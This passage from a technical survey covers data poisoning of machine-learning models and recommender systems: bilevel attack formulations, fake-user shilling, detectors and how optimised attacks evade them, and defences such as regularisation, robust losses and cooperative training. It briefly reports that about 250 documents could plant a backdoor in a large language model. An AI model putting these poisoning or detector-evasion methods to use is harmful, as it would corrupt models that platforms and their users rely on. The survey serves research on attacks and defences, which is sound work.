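None of the 128 runs proved its attack optimal within the one-hour limit. The new formulation reduced the largest optimality gap from 227 per cent, under the direct single-level form, to 78.3 per cent. The smallest gap was 4.2 per cent under both. The direct form never improved on a bound of roughly N log 2, which can be calculated without optimisation.

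A small gap does not always measure a system's exposure precisely. On the stock market data, the attack could do almost no damage because the clean model was right only 51 per cent of the time. A model that gave every day a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of about 260.

A bound on the loss may limit the number of errors only loosely, as the biopsy data show. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so a total loss of 73.8 is compatible with up to 106 errors among the 205 clean training examples. The attack found by the searches lowered test accuracy by only 1.4 points, but the proof cannot rule out a disastrous attack on these data.

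The gap is more likely due to a loose bound than to a weak attack. One version of the solver found an attack within about 0.02 of the best known loss in all 32 combinations of data set and budget, and the other versions often found nearly the same value. The extra calculations also tightened the limits on the clean examples but hardly changed those on the planted ones. The planted examples' values of *a* could still lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so the relaxed problem allows many solutions that a real attacker could not achieve.

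### Linear regression and categories

Linear regression uses a squared-error loss, which has no sigmoid. Jagielski and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, presented the first systematic study of poisoning attacks against linear regression. They adapted an attack from classification and designed a fast statistical attack that needs very little knowledge of the training process.

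*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (2026), by Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, uses the single-level reformulation. The attacker chooses the features of the planted examples to maximise the model's mean squared error on the genuine ones. According to Costa and colleagues, the resulting attacks beat an earlier benchmark. However, the solver reaches only a local optimum, so a more damaging attack could still exist.

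*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) deals with features that are categories, such as the neighbourhood of a house. The usual encoding gives each neighbourhood its own column, with a 1 in the column for the house's neighbourhood and a 0 in the others. Earlier attacks treated these entries as continuous and rounded them afterwards. The optimisation might then place a house 40 per cent in one neighbourhood and 30 per cent in each of two others. Rounding puts it in the first, even if putting it in one of the others would do more damage. The same problem arises when attacks on recommenders round fractional clicks.

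Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead require every entry to be 0 or 1 and the entries for each feature to sum to 1. The optimality conditions contain products of three unknowns, because the prediction for a planted example multiplies its features by the coefficients, and the conditions multiply the prediction error by a feature again. A product can be rewritten exactly with linear constraints if two of its unknowns are 0-or-1 choices, but otherwise a bilinear term remains.

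They also prove limits on the coefficients by working out how far planted data can move a ridge regression model. Even so, Costa and colleagues report that solvers found the global optimum only for toy examples. For larger problems, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use a heuristic that optimises the numerical features with the single-level form and handles the categories separately. It produced larger errors than the previous benchmark on every data set they tested, so modelling the categories properly was worthwhile even without a global solution.

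### Is the second level necessary?

If solvers rarely find the global maximum, a much simpler method may do nearly as well. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue this for linear classifiers in *The Hammer and the Nut*. Their attack plants examples that have one class's label but lie where the genuine examples of another class are densest. Against a classifier of handwritten digits, for instance, it might plant a typical-looking 4 labelled "0".

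The attack estimates density by summing bell-shaped curves centred on genuine examples. It builds each planted image as a weighted mixture of genuine ones, 15 for digits and 30 for colour photographs, and adjusts only the weights. It therefore optimises 15 numbers instead of 784 pixel values for a digit, and 30 instead of 3,072 colour values for a photograph. It does not need the owner's training data and never retrains the model.

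Cinà and colleagues compared the attack with two gradient attacks on the bilevel problem, with poisoned images making up 20 per cent of the training data. The attack did comparable damage, and sometimes more when the classifier was weakly regularised. It was also faster. Against a support vector machine that distinguished the digits 4 and 0, it took 11 seconds, compared with 123 for a gradient attack. Against logistic regression on photographs of frogs and ships, it took 9 seconds, compared with 16,851, or nearly five hours.

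This result is good evidence against using a slow gradient search on small linear problems, but weaker evidence about the worst case. The two slower attacks are local searches that can stop at a poor maximum, although the paper describes them as exact solutions of the bilevel problem. The heuristic matched them, but all three may fall well short of the best attack. The training sets were also small, with 300 or 400 clean images. A rule based only on density has no outer objective, so it offers no direct way to promote one item or change one prediction.

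### Choosing the damaged model first

An attacker can also avoid the nested problem by splitting it into two steps. The attacker first chooses a target model that would achieve the goal, then looks for data to plant that would make training produce that model. Mei and Zhu used a target model in some of their 2015 experiments, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* develops the idea further in its KKT attack.

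The second step is easier because the target parameters are known numbers. In the one-number example without a penalty, suppose the attacker wants an estimate of 0.15. At that value, the slope of the loss on the nine genuine ratings is 18 × 0.15 = 2.7. A planted rating p adds −2(p − 0.15) to the slope. The two cancel when p = 1.5, so the attacker can find the rating to plant without retraining the model.

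For a classifier with two classes, the KKT attack also uses a theorem that reduces the attacker's search to two distinct examples. If some planted set produces the target model, so does a set of the same size or smaller that contains only copies of two examples, one from each class. Costa and colleagues point out that the theorem allows fractional copies, so it does not always hold for a budget of whole examples.

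*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that chooses planted examples one at a time. At each step, the attack trains the current model and finds the example on which its loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most. Adding that example pushes training most strongly towards the target. The paper proves that, for convex losses with a suitable penalty, the largest remaining difference in loss shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)/T, where T is the number of planted examples.

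They also prove a lower bound on the number of planted examples needed to reach a target model θ_T exactly. Leaving out the penalty terms, the number must be at least

[L(D, θ_T) − L(D, θ)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_T; x, y)],

for any other model θ, where ℓ is the loss on a single example. The top line is θ's advantage over the target on the clean data. The bottom line is the most that one planted example can take away from that advantage. With fewer examples, θ would still have a lower training loss than the target, and training would not choose the target.

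Suppose the attacker in the one-number example wants an estimate of 0.3. If θ is the clean estimate of 0, the formula gives a bound of 0.81/1.11 = 0.73, so the attacker needs at least one planted rating. Values of θ close to 0.3 raise the bound to as much as 1.59, so the attacker needs at least two, and two ratings of 1.65 are enough. Because the bound depends so much on θ, Suya and colleagues compute it for every intermediate model their attack produces and keep the highest value.

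In a test on census data with 15,682 training examples, the goal was to make a support vector machine classify a whole group of low-income people as high-income. For one group, the attack planted 1,866 examples and reduced accuracy to 0.5 per cent, while the KKT attack with the same number left it at 15.4 per cent. The lower bound shows that no attack could have produced the same model with fewer than 1,667 examples.

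The bound was less tight for a classifier of the digits 1 and 7. Suya and colleagues' attack used 1,737 planted images to lower accuracy from 98.9 to 94.6 per cent, while the lower bound was 874 images. The KKT attack did slightly better on this task, lowering accuracy to 94.3 per cent. The two methods differed most on logistic regression, where the KKT attack's optimisation problem is highly non-convex. On one group in the census data, the KKT attack left accuracy at 95.8 per cent, while Suya and colleagues' attack reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

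However, these lower bounds apply to a particular target model, whereas an attacker usually cares about a result, such as misclassifying a certain group of people. Many different classifiers give the same result, and some may take far fewer planted examples to produce than the chosen target. Suya and colleagues choose their targets with a heuristic and leave finding the best one to later work. Finding the most harmful target that a given number of planted examples can produce requires solving the full bilevel problem.

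The two-step approach can also fail because the attacker chooses the target before checking what the permitted data can produce. In the one-number example, a single rating of at most 2 cannot produce an estimate of 0.3. With only one parameter, the attacker's best option is still to get as close to the target as possible. With many parameters, the reachable model closest to an unreachable target may do little harm, while another reachable model does a lot. The full problem avoids this because it considers only models that the permitted data can produce.

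### Neural networks

In 2022, the evidence suggested that availability attacks did limited damage to neural networks. When Lu and colleagues added poisoned data equal to 3 per cent of the training set, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 94.95 to 89.41 per cent. Simply changing labels lowered it only to 94.79 per cent.

Older methods did even worse. Against a convolutional network for handwritten digits, Muñoz-González and colleagues' back-gradient attack ran for 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Lu and colleagues' attack took 75 hours and lowered it by 1.11 points. An attack that gave both sides the same loss raised accuracy by 0.42 points. These results do not limit how strong later attacks could be. In the 2026 experiments, a more accurate solver, using better curvature estimates, made the same attack considerably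 stronger.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, improved the hypergradient by unrolling the whole training run. To limit memory use, their algorithm saves a few checkpoints and repeats parts of the training to recover the steps between them. If it divides the run into k parts, each part into k smaller ones, and so on, it stores only about k logₖ(T) steps at a time for a run of T steps. With k = 10 and T = 1,000, it stores about 30 steps at a time but runs the training about four times. For a model the size of BERT-base, this reduces the memory for the parameters from about 440 gigabytes to 13.

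Exact hypergradients of ordinary training were often infinite or useless, because tiny changes in the data had erratic effects on the trained model. To make the model respond more smoothly, Engstrom and colleagues replaced one type of pooling layer, moved the normalisation layers, and scaled down the final output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

The attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5 per cent, with any images that had valid pixel values. Test accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent, below the 83 per cent that a single-layer network reached on clean data. Gradient Cancelling, a two-step attack that first finds a bad model and then looks for data to produce it, lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in the same test. The original Gradient Cancelling paper reported a larger drop, but it did not require valid pixel values. These results fit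 the explanation that a strict budget makes target models unreachable, and they are the clearest case so far in which attacking the full bilevel problem works better than the two-step approach.

The owner of a real system would not redesign the network to help the attacker. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a standard version on the same planted images, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. This drop of more than 10 points was about 4 points smaller than the drop on the redesigned network. The search for an attack was local, so neither drop is an upper limit on the possible damage.

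Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, found far greater damage under assumptions they describe as a worst case. They started from a gradient attack, in which the attacker tampers directly with the updates that training makes to the model, and then constructed data points whose gradients imitate the malicious ones. Planting as little as 1 per cent of the data reduced neural networks to the accuracy of random guessing. Because this attack did more damage than Engstrom and colleagues' attack with a smaller share of planted data, Engstrom and colleagues' result cannot be the worst case for every attacker with a 2.5 per cent budget.

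Integrity attacks may not need optimisation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents written without optimisation could plant a backdoor in a large language model.

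## Detecting planted profiles

The attacks described so far have to stay within a budget, but in most of the experiments nobody inspects the fake users before training. A platform can first remove any data that looks suspicious, a step known as sanitisation. Wang and colleagues divide the filters for recommender data into supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples of fake and genuine users; clustering methods, which look for unusual groups; and confidence-based methods, which estimate how far to trust each record. All three need some visible difference between planted and genuine profiles.

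### What a detector can use

Planted profiles can differ from genuine ones in their choice of items. Genuine users mostly rate popular items, so a profile that draws its items at random from the whole catalogue stands out. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) flags any user whose share of unpopular items exceeds a threshold.

The values of the ratings are a second signal. A common measure is the rating deviation from mean agreement, which divides each rating's distance from the item's mean by the number of ratings the item has, then averages the results across the profile. A 5 for a film with a mean of 3 contributes 0.5 if the film has four ratings, but only 0.002 if it has 1,000. The measure is therefore most sensitive to attacks on obscure items, which a few fake ratings can also move furthest.

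Detectors can also compare profiles with each other. SemanticShield reduces each user's row of the table to a few main directions of variation and flags users who are too similar to somebody else. Accounts that divide an attack between them may avoid this. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Vo and Nguyen (2026) found that a coordinated group of adaptive accounts weakened representative detectors, and they suggest that defences may have to address whole campaigns. Even when the rows look different, the vectors that a trained model assigns to fake users may lie close together, so a detector can also search those vectors for clusters.

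A platform also has much data besides ratings. SemanticShield gives a language model the titles and descriptions of the items in a suspicious user's history, and the model judges whether a genuine person would plausibly have chosen them. This advantage may not last, since attacks are being adapted to such data. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) observe that earlier attacks were stealthy when the data contained only ratings, and they extend one to recommenders that use additional features.

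The bilevel problems in the earlier sections also leave out timing. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, from 2023, points out that timestamps are often available but that earlier work neglected them. It describes an attack by how long in advance it started and how long it lasted. Limits on these two quantities can give some protection even when the number of planted examples is unlimited. Platforms may also hold registration details, device records and payment histories, which the bilevel problems leave out too. A fake profile with normal-looking ratings could therefore still belong to an account that looks clearly abnormal.

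### A detector as a constraint on the attacker

Let S be the sanitisation rule, which takes a data set and returns what is left after removals. The attacker's problem becomes

maximise A(θ*) over all D_p in F, where θ* minimises L(S(D ∪ D_p), θ) over θ.

An attacker who knows the detection rule S will generally choose data that pass it, because planted data that S removes usually achieve nothing. The rule's benefit to the owner is how much it reduces the maximum effect such an attacker can achieve. Its detection rate against existing attacks does not measure this benefit, because those attackers chose their data without taking S into account.

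In the one-number example, a detector can catch every instance of the old attack and still remove less than half of the possible damage. Suppose that the nine genuine ratings are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, with no penalty. Without a detector, the attacker plants a 2 and raises the estimate from 0 to 0.2. Now suppose the owner deletes every rating more than 1 away from zero. This rule always catches the planted 2 and returns the estimate to 0. But an attacker who knows the rule plants a 1, which survives. The rule also deletes the genuine −2 and 2, so eight ratings remain and the estimate is 1/8 = 0.125.

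A stricter rule does not help here. If the owner deletes everything more than 0.5 from zero, only the three genuine zeros remain, and a planted 0.5 again gives an estimate of 0.5/4 = 0.125. The owner has now lost six genuine ratings instead of two. An evaluation should therefore measure both the damage that remains possible and the genuine data lost at each setting of the detector. If two detectors lose the same amount of genuine data, the better one leaves less damage possible.

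A search for evasive attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage still possible despite detection. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* derives approximate upper bounds on the loss for owners who remove outliers before training.

Detectors that catch old attacks often miss newer ones, even when nobody has optimised the new attacks against them. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested several detectors on MovieLens-1M. PCA-VarSelect, an older method based on principal components, caught 75 per cent of the fake users from a bandwagon attack but none from four more recent attacks, including CLeaR. DGA-MFCA, which looks for groups of users who act together, caught every fake user from a random attack but only 15 per cent of those from CLeaR.

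### Fake users that resemble real ones

Li and colleagues (2016) checked whether a paired t-test, a simple statistical test, could tell their fake users from genuine ones by comparing the items each group had rated. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were the same. For the plain attack, which chose items at random, p was below 0.05, the usual threshold for concluding that two groups differ.

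They then added a prior, a probability distribution that favours profiles like those of genuine users. For each item, the prior is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the genuine ratings. A constant β sets the weight of the attacker's utility relative to the prior, and a smaller β makes the attack weaker but harder to detect. With β = 0.6, the p-value rose to about 0.7, while the attack moved the predictions only slightly less than before.

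A p-value of 0.7 means that this test found no evidence of a difference, which does not show that the profiles were indistinguishable. The prior treats every item separately, so it does not reproduce correlations between items, such as the tendency of people who like one film to like certain others. Li and colleagues suggest that defenders could look for changes in these correlations.

Fang and colleagues tried a stronger detector in 2020. They computed six features from each user's ratings, including the deviation measure described above. For each attack, they trained a separate support vector machine on 800 of that attack's fake users and 800 genuine users. The classifiers were most likely to catch the fake users from Li and colleagues' plain attack, but overall they missed a large fraction of fake users.

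Fang and colleagues then removed every flagged account and retrained the recommender, which roughly measures the remaining damage. The table shows the average HR@10 on Yelp, in per cent, for three sizes of attack.

| Attack | 0.5% fake, no detector | 0.5%, after removal | 1%, no detector | 1%, after removal | 5%, no detector | 5%, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' plain attack | 16.23 | 0.62 | 41.62 | 11.43 | 64.42 | 40.81 |
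| The same with the prior | 17.57 | 2.78 | 41.01 | 15.85 | 64.31 | 42.23 |
| Fang and colleagues' influential-user attack | 22.62 | 4.74 | 44.15 | 18.31 | 68.13 | 45.01 |

The detector worked well against small attacks. With 0.5 per cent fake users, it removed 96 per cent of the plain attack's hit ratio and 79 per cent of the influential-user attack's. With 5 per cent, about two thirds of the effect survived for all three attacks. The last column can be read as the effect of having fewer fake accounts. After removal, the 5 per cent influential-user attack did about as well as an undetected attack with a fifth as many accounts. An attacker who can create more accounts can therefore make up for the losses.

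In the table, resembling genuine users also appears to weaken the attack very little. Before removal, the attack with the prior had nearly the same hit ratio as the plain attack. After removal, its hit ratio was higher at every size, and more than four times as high with 0.5 per cent fake users.

These tests favoured the defender in two ways. Each classifier was trained on hundreds of examples of the attack it faced, which a real platform may not have, and the attackers had not optimised against the classifier. An attacker who knew the six features could therefore achieve hit ratios at least as high as those measured after removal.

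Tang and colleagues looked for traces of their own attack in the Gowalla check-ins. The fake users' venues had almost the same spread of popularity as those of genuine users, so popularity was little help in detecting them. They then reduced the users' vectors to two dimensions and plotted them. With vectors from WRMF, the surrogate model, fake users from a simple random attack formed a cluster, but the optimised ones did not. With vectors from Mult-VAE, a model the attacker had not used, the optimised fake users looked suspicious.

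A defender can therefore benefit from training a second model of a different kind and searching its vector space for fake users. Tang and colleagues add that once a platform has identified a few fake users, it should also suspect their neighbours in that space. The evidence is a visual inspection of plots from one data set, with no detection rate or count of false alarms. The attacker in that test also optimised against a single surrogate model, and one who used several might leave a different pattern.

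### Sanitisation in classifiers

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, shows most clearly how attacks under a constraint differ from older attacks. They tested five sanitisation defences for classifiers, including detectors based on nearest-neighbour distance, training loss and singular values. The defences defeated every existing attack tested, but none of those attacks took the defences into account.

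Koh and colleagues made evading the detector a constraint in the attacker's problem. Planted data equal to 3 per cent of the training set then raised the test error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB film reviews. These results date from 2018 and concern simple classifiers, but the reasoning applies to any detector that the attacker can model.

Some attacks exploit the fact that anomaly detectors look for isolated points. Planted points that lie near one another can make each other look normal. A different detector can use this closeness to find them. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, do this for Beta Poisoning, Cinà and colleagues' density-based attack, whose planted examples end up packed together near the mean of the class under attack.

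Gulciftci and Gursoy propose four detectors. The first flags a point if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small. The second compares the majority label among a point's nearest neighbours with the majority label in a neighbourhood twice as large. The other two measure a point's distance to the mean of the class under attack, one with a fixed threshold and the other by clustering the distances. In tests on the digits 4 and 6 and on photographs of aeroplanes and ships, with a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, the first detector and the fixed-threshold detector caught every planted image with no false alarms.

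The perfect scores depend on thresholds that Gulciftci and Gursoy chose for the best accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires knowing which images were planted. The detectors missed planted images when the thresholds were too low and flagged genuine ones when they were too high. The attack is also easy to recognise, because nothing in its objective discourages near-copies. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks optimised to evade their detectors to future work, so it is unknown how much damage such attacks could still do.

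### When removing data makes things worse

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, put the trade-off directly into the outer objective. Their attacker maximises

α × (error on validation data) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection),

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. The attacker does not know which defence the owner uses, and optimises against an unprotected model. The researchers tested linear regression on four data sets, which covered loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances, and neural networks on the first two.

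They judged each defence by the percentage by which it lowered the poisoned model's test error. For most defences this figure was negative when α was 0.1, so the owner would have done better to train on all the data. Even with α = 1, some defences helped only while planted points were below about 15 per cent of the data. Part of the negative result at α = 0.1 may be due to the attack doing less damage, rather than to its evading detection. The defence then has less to repair, and any genuine data it discards count against it.

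A defence that discards the points that fit worst can do harm, because those points are not always the planted ones. TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeatedly looks for the subset of the data with the lowest training loss and trains on that. The nine genuine ratings from before and a planted 1 together give an estimate of 0.1. If TRIM has to discard one rating, it removes the genuine −2, because that reduces the squared error most. The estimate then rises to 3/9 = 0.33, which more than triples the effect of the attack.

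Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance, and rejects points too many standard deviations from the mean. Unlike TRIM, it needs no estimate of how many points are planted. When planted points disagree with genuine ones, the model's noise estimate rises, so the band of accepted values widens and the defence discards fewer genuine points. The printed rule compares the absolute value of the observation with that of the band's upper edge. This is presumably a misprint, since with a prediction of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 the rule would accept a value of 0. The rule was presumably meant to use the observation's distance from the prediction.

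BayesClean was competitive with other defences when there were few planted points and better than most once they exceeded 20 to 30 per cent. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss planted points at around 24 per cent, even when given their number. A method that used a small trusted data set also did well, except on house prices. Results on neural networks were weaker, and performance sometimes fell.

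These proportions are far above the 1 per cent of fake users in most recommender experiments, and the paper justifies them with the example of sensors that share one vulnerability. The attacker also did not optimise against BayesClean. A band that widens as the data get noisier admits more points, both planted and genuine, and an attacker who knew the rule might be able to exploit that.

### The cost of false alarms

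Detection in a recommender is harder than the error rates suggest, because nearly all users are genuine. Li, Zhou and colleagues added 60 fake users to the 6,040 genuine users of MovieLens-1M, or 1 per cent. One existing detector, CBS, caught 95 per cent of the fake users on average and flagged only 1.59 per cent of the genuine ones. That is 57 fake accounts and 96 genuine people, so only 37 per cent of the flagged accounts were fake. In general, if a share π of all accounts is fake, and a detector flags a share d of the fake accounts and f of the genuine ones, the fake share of flagged accounts is

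πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

With the same error rates and only six fake users instead of 60, the figure would fall to about 6 per cent.

The table applies this calculation to the average rates that Li, Zhou and colleagues give for six attacks on MovieLens-1M.

| Detector | Fake users caught (of 60) | Genuine users flagged (of 6,040) | Fake share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 13 | 1,014 | 1% |
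| GAGE (clusters users in a graph) | 24 | 1,502 | 2% |
| DGA-MFCA | 35 | 608 | 5% |
| CBS | 57 | 96 | 37% |
| Language model without special training | 56 | 43 | 56% |
| SemanticShield | 60 | 4 | 93% |

SemanticShield's main advantage is its low rate of false alarms. It also caught 97 to 100 per cent of the fake users from two attacks absent from its training data. However, it had learned from labelled examples of the other six attacks, and none of the eight attackers tried to evade it. The results show that item descriptions carry useful information, but not what an attacker who anticipated the audit could still do.

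The same arithmetic applies to Gulciftci and Gursoy's weakest detector, which compares neighbourhoods. On handwritten digits, it caught all the planted images, and 54.5 per cent of the images it flagged were planted. Since a fifth of the data were planted, it must have flagged about 21 per cent of the genuine images. If only 1 per cent of the data had been planted and the error rates were the same, about 95 per cent of the images it flagged would have been genuine.

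Most of the signals measure how unusual a user is, so false alarms are more common for genuine users with unusual profiles. A student of silent cinema rates a high share of unpopular items. A harsh critic of little-known films deviates strongly from the mean on items with few ratings. A household that shares one account may produce a mixture of cartoons and horror films that a language model scores as implausible. Similarity filters have the opposite bias and can flag two new users who have each rated the same few blockbusters.

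The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the platform does next. Closing an account punishes its owner, who may not notice if the platform only leaves the account's ratings out of training. But leaving out ratings also affects other people, because users with unusual tastes supply much of the data on obscure items. In Fang and colleagues' experiments on Yelp, the targets' average hit ratio without any attack fell from 0.15 to 0.10 per cent with the detector in use. The targets were randomly chosen businesses, most of them with few ratings, so the loss of some genuine raters is a plausible cause. Removing those raters can also make an obscure item easier to attack, because any fake rating the detector misses then has a larger effect on the item.

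## Training methods and guarantees that anticipate the attack

Besides filtering the data, the owner can change the training itself so that planted data that pass the filter move the model less. In the one-number example with p = 2, the trained estimate falls from 0.2 with no penalty to 0.167 with a penalty of λ = 2 and 0.1 with λ = 10.

The drawback is that this biases the estimate toward zero. If the nine genuine ratings averaged 1 and nobody attacked, the right estimate would be 1, but training would give 9/(9 + λ), which is 0.82 for λ = 2 and 0.47 for λ = 10.

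In matrix factorisation, the penalty gives the most protection to items with few ratings, but it also reduces the influence of their genuine ratings the most. In the earlier example where every user has a value of 1, raising λ from 1 to 11 halves the effect of a fake user's extra star on a film with nine raters, but lowers it by only 1 per cent for a film with 999.

### Learning the penalty under attack

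The best value of λ depends on the attack, which the owner does not know in advance. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, therefore made λ part of the bilevel problem. The owner holds a small validation set of trusted examples and wants a low loss on it, while the attacker wants a high one:

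minimise over λ the maximum over D_p in F of L_val(θ*),

where θ* minimises the penalised training loss on D ∪ D_p. The method unrolls a limited number of training steps to get the hypergradient with respect to both the planted data and λ. It then moves the planted data uphill and λ downhill, and repeats.

The right λ depends on the attack. Suppose that the trusted ratings and the nine genuine training ratings all average 0.5. Without an attack, λ = 0 gives an estimate of exactly 0.5. If the attacker plants one rating of 2, the estimate becomes 6.5/(10 + λ), and the owner restores it to 0.5 by choosing λ = 3. If the attacker plants two such ratings, the owner needs λ = 6.

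Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with three pairs of image classes: the digits 0 and 8, T-shirts and pullovers, and dogs and fish. When they tuned λ on clean data and kept it fixed, the test error rose sharply with the number of planted examples. A very large fixed λ kept the error nearly level but made the classifier clearly worse when there was no attack. The learned λ did as well as the tuned λ on clean data and about as well as the very large λ under strong attacks.

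They therefore object that Xiao and colleagues' 2015 attacks on LASSO and ridge regression held the penalty fixed, which overstates the damage to an owner who retunes it. The same objection applies to newer results from Costa and colleagues, who set λ = 1 for every data set and budget, so the 29-point loss of accuracy they report on banknotes is for an owner who never adjusts the penalty. They also note that their training loss is a sum, so a fixed λ becomes a weaker penalty per example as the data set grows.

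Much of the benefit comes from the trusted data. A longer version of the work, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), explains that ordinary cross-validation cannot replace this data, because it tunes λ on parts of the training data, any of which may contain planted examples. In its experiments the owner had 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones, and the attacker replaced up to 35 per cent of the training images. As the share of planted images grew, the learned λ rose and then levelled off. The LASSO penalty helped about as much as the squared one. A larger trusted set also has a drawback for the owner, because the attacker in these worst-case tests knows its contents and optimises against it.

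A penalty also helps only against attacks that push the parameters away from zero. In the example with an average of 0.5, an attacker who plants −2 pulls the estimate down to 0.25, and any positive λ pulls it down further, so the owner's best choice is λ = 0. An attacker who wants the largest error would choose −2, because against an owner with no penalty it shifts the estimate by 0.25, while planting 2 shifts it by only 0.15. The classifiers in the experiments were easier to protect because planted examples made their coefficients larger, and the penalty limits large coefficients.

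The formula, read literally, assumes the owner fixes λ before the attacker moves. An owner who tunes λ after the data arrive can do at least as well, so the formula does not overstate how well the owner can do. However, the gradient search finds only a local solution.

### Losses that discount bad fits

A penalty weakens the influence of every rating, genuine or false, whereas a robust loss limits the influence of ratings that fit badly. Under squared error, a rating pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from it. Under absolute error, every rating pulls equally hard, and the best estimate is the median. If the genuine ratings are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, planting one or two 2s raises the mean but leaves the median at 0. Planting four raises the median to 1 and the mean only to 0.62, so the robust estimate is better only when there are few planted ratings.

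*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2023) describes two such defences for matrix factorisation. Least trimmed squares matrix factorisation, from 2010, ignores a fixed percentage of the ratings, those with the largest errors. Robust matrix factorisation, from 2017, uses a training objective that is less sensitive to manipulation. Like TRIM, both can fail because the ratings that fit worst are not always the planted ones. When fake users supply most of an item's ratings, as in Fang and colleagues' Yelp experiments, a loss that follows the majority would fit the fake ratings and treat the genuine ones as errors.

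Theorems on robust matrix completion give stronger guarantees under stricter assumptions. They assume the observed table is the sum of a low-rank table of true preferences and a table of errors that is mostly zeros. Training minimises the nuclear norm of the preference table plus a multiple of the sum of absolute values in the error table. Under suitable conditions, this recovers the true preferences exactly, however large the errors are. The standard conditions are that the errors fall at random positions and that the true table's structure is not concentrated in a few rows or columns.

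Fake users break the first condition because their errors fill whole rows and are concentrated in the target's column. A hundred fake users with the same profile add at most one to the table's rank, so the method can mistake their profile for a genuine taste shared by a hundred people. Other theorems allow entire rows to be false, but they require the false rows to be few enough and every important direction of taste to have support from many genuine users, which rare tastes lack.

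Xu and colleagues propose correcting the model each time it makes recommendations. The owner first trains the model as usual. When Anna asks for recommendations, the system finds the users whose vectors are closest to hers, trains the model a little further on their data alone, produces her list, and then restores the original parameters. The extra training is meant to make the model forget fake users who are not among Anna's neighbours.

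Xu and colleagues prove that, for a smooth and strongly convex loss, this extra training approaches the best model for the neighbours' data at a steady rate. The theorem does not cover matrix factorisation, which is not convex, and it does not guarantee that the neighbours are genuine. They argue that fake users are rare overall and should be rarer still among anyone's neighbours. The second claim is weak, because an attacker who wants to reach Anna has reason to place fake users near her. Their own plots of two attacks show planted profiles among genuine ones.

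### Training that simulates an attack

The minimax problem for λ is a special case of a more general one. Let s be any choice the owner can make about training, such as a penalty, a loss function or some extra data. The owner wants to

minimise over s the maximum over D_p in F of A(θ*), where θ* minimises L_s(D ∪ D_p, θ).

This problem has three levels. Evaluating a single s requires solving the attacker's whole bilevel problem. This can rarely be done exactly, so practical methods replace the middle level with something that takes less computation.

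Adversarial training for recommenders usually perturbs the model's parameters instead of the data. Each step finds the small change to the user and item vectors that most increases the training loss, then trains the model to perform well with that change applied. This takes roughly one extra gradient computation per step. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) argues that an attack may affect only a minority of users, and that using the same small perturbation size for everyone protects those vulnerable users too little. A newer method, PamaCF, sets each user's perturbation size according to the scale of that user's vector.

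Wu and colleagues proposed adversarial poisoning training (APT) in 2021. The recommender's owner adds fake users to the training data to lower the recommender's error. During training, the method estimates which fake profiles would lower the error most.

The one-number example suggests that this might weaken later attacks but not undo an earlier one. After the attacker plants a 2, ten extra ratings of 0 would cut the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1. But the owner sees only the poisoned data, in which the best estimate is 0.2. Ten extra ratings of 0.2 would leave the estimate unchanged, though they would roughly halve the effect of any later planted rating.

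### Three models that train each other

The defence in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also adds invented ratings, but it doesn't simulate an attack. The owner first trains three matrix factorisation models for one to four passes over the data. In each later round, two of the models predict the missing ratings and round them to whole stars. Wherever the two agree, their prediction becomes an extra training example for the third model. The models take turns receiving these examples, and after training the first model makes the recommendations.

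The extra ratings can greatly outnumber the real ones. The smaller MovieLens data set, for example, has 100,000 ratings and about 1.5 million empty cells. This may be why the method works, since a fake rating has less influence on a film with many ratings, even if most of them are predictions. Training takes longer because the owner trains three models and because training time grows with the number of added ratings. On the larger MovieLens data set, Wang and colleagues used only a fifth of the agreed predictions to save time. Making recommendations takes no longer than before.

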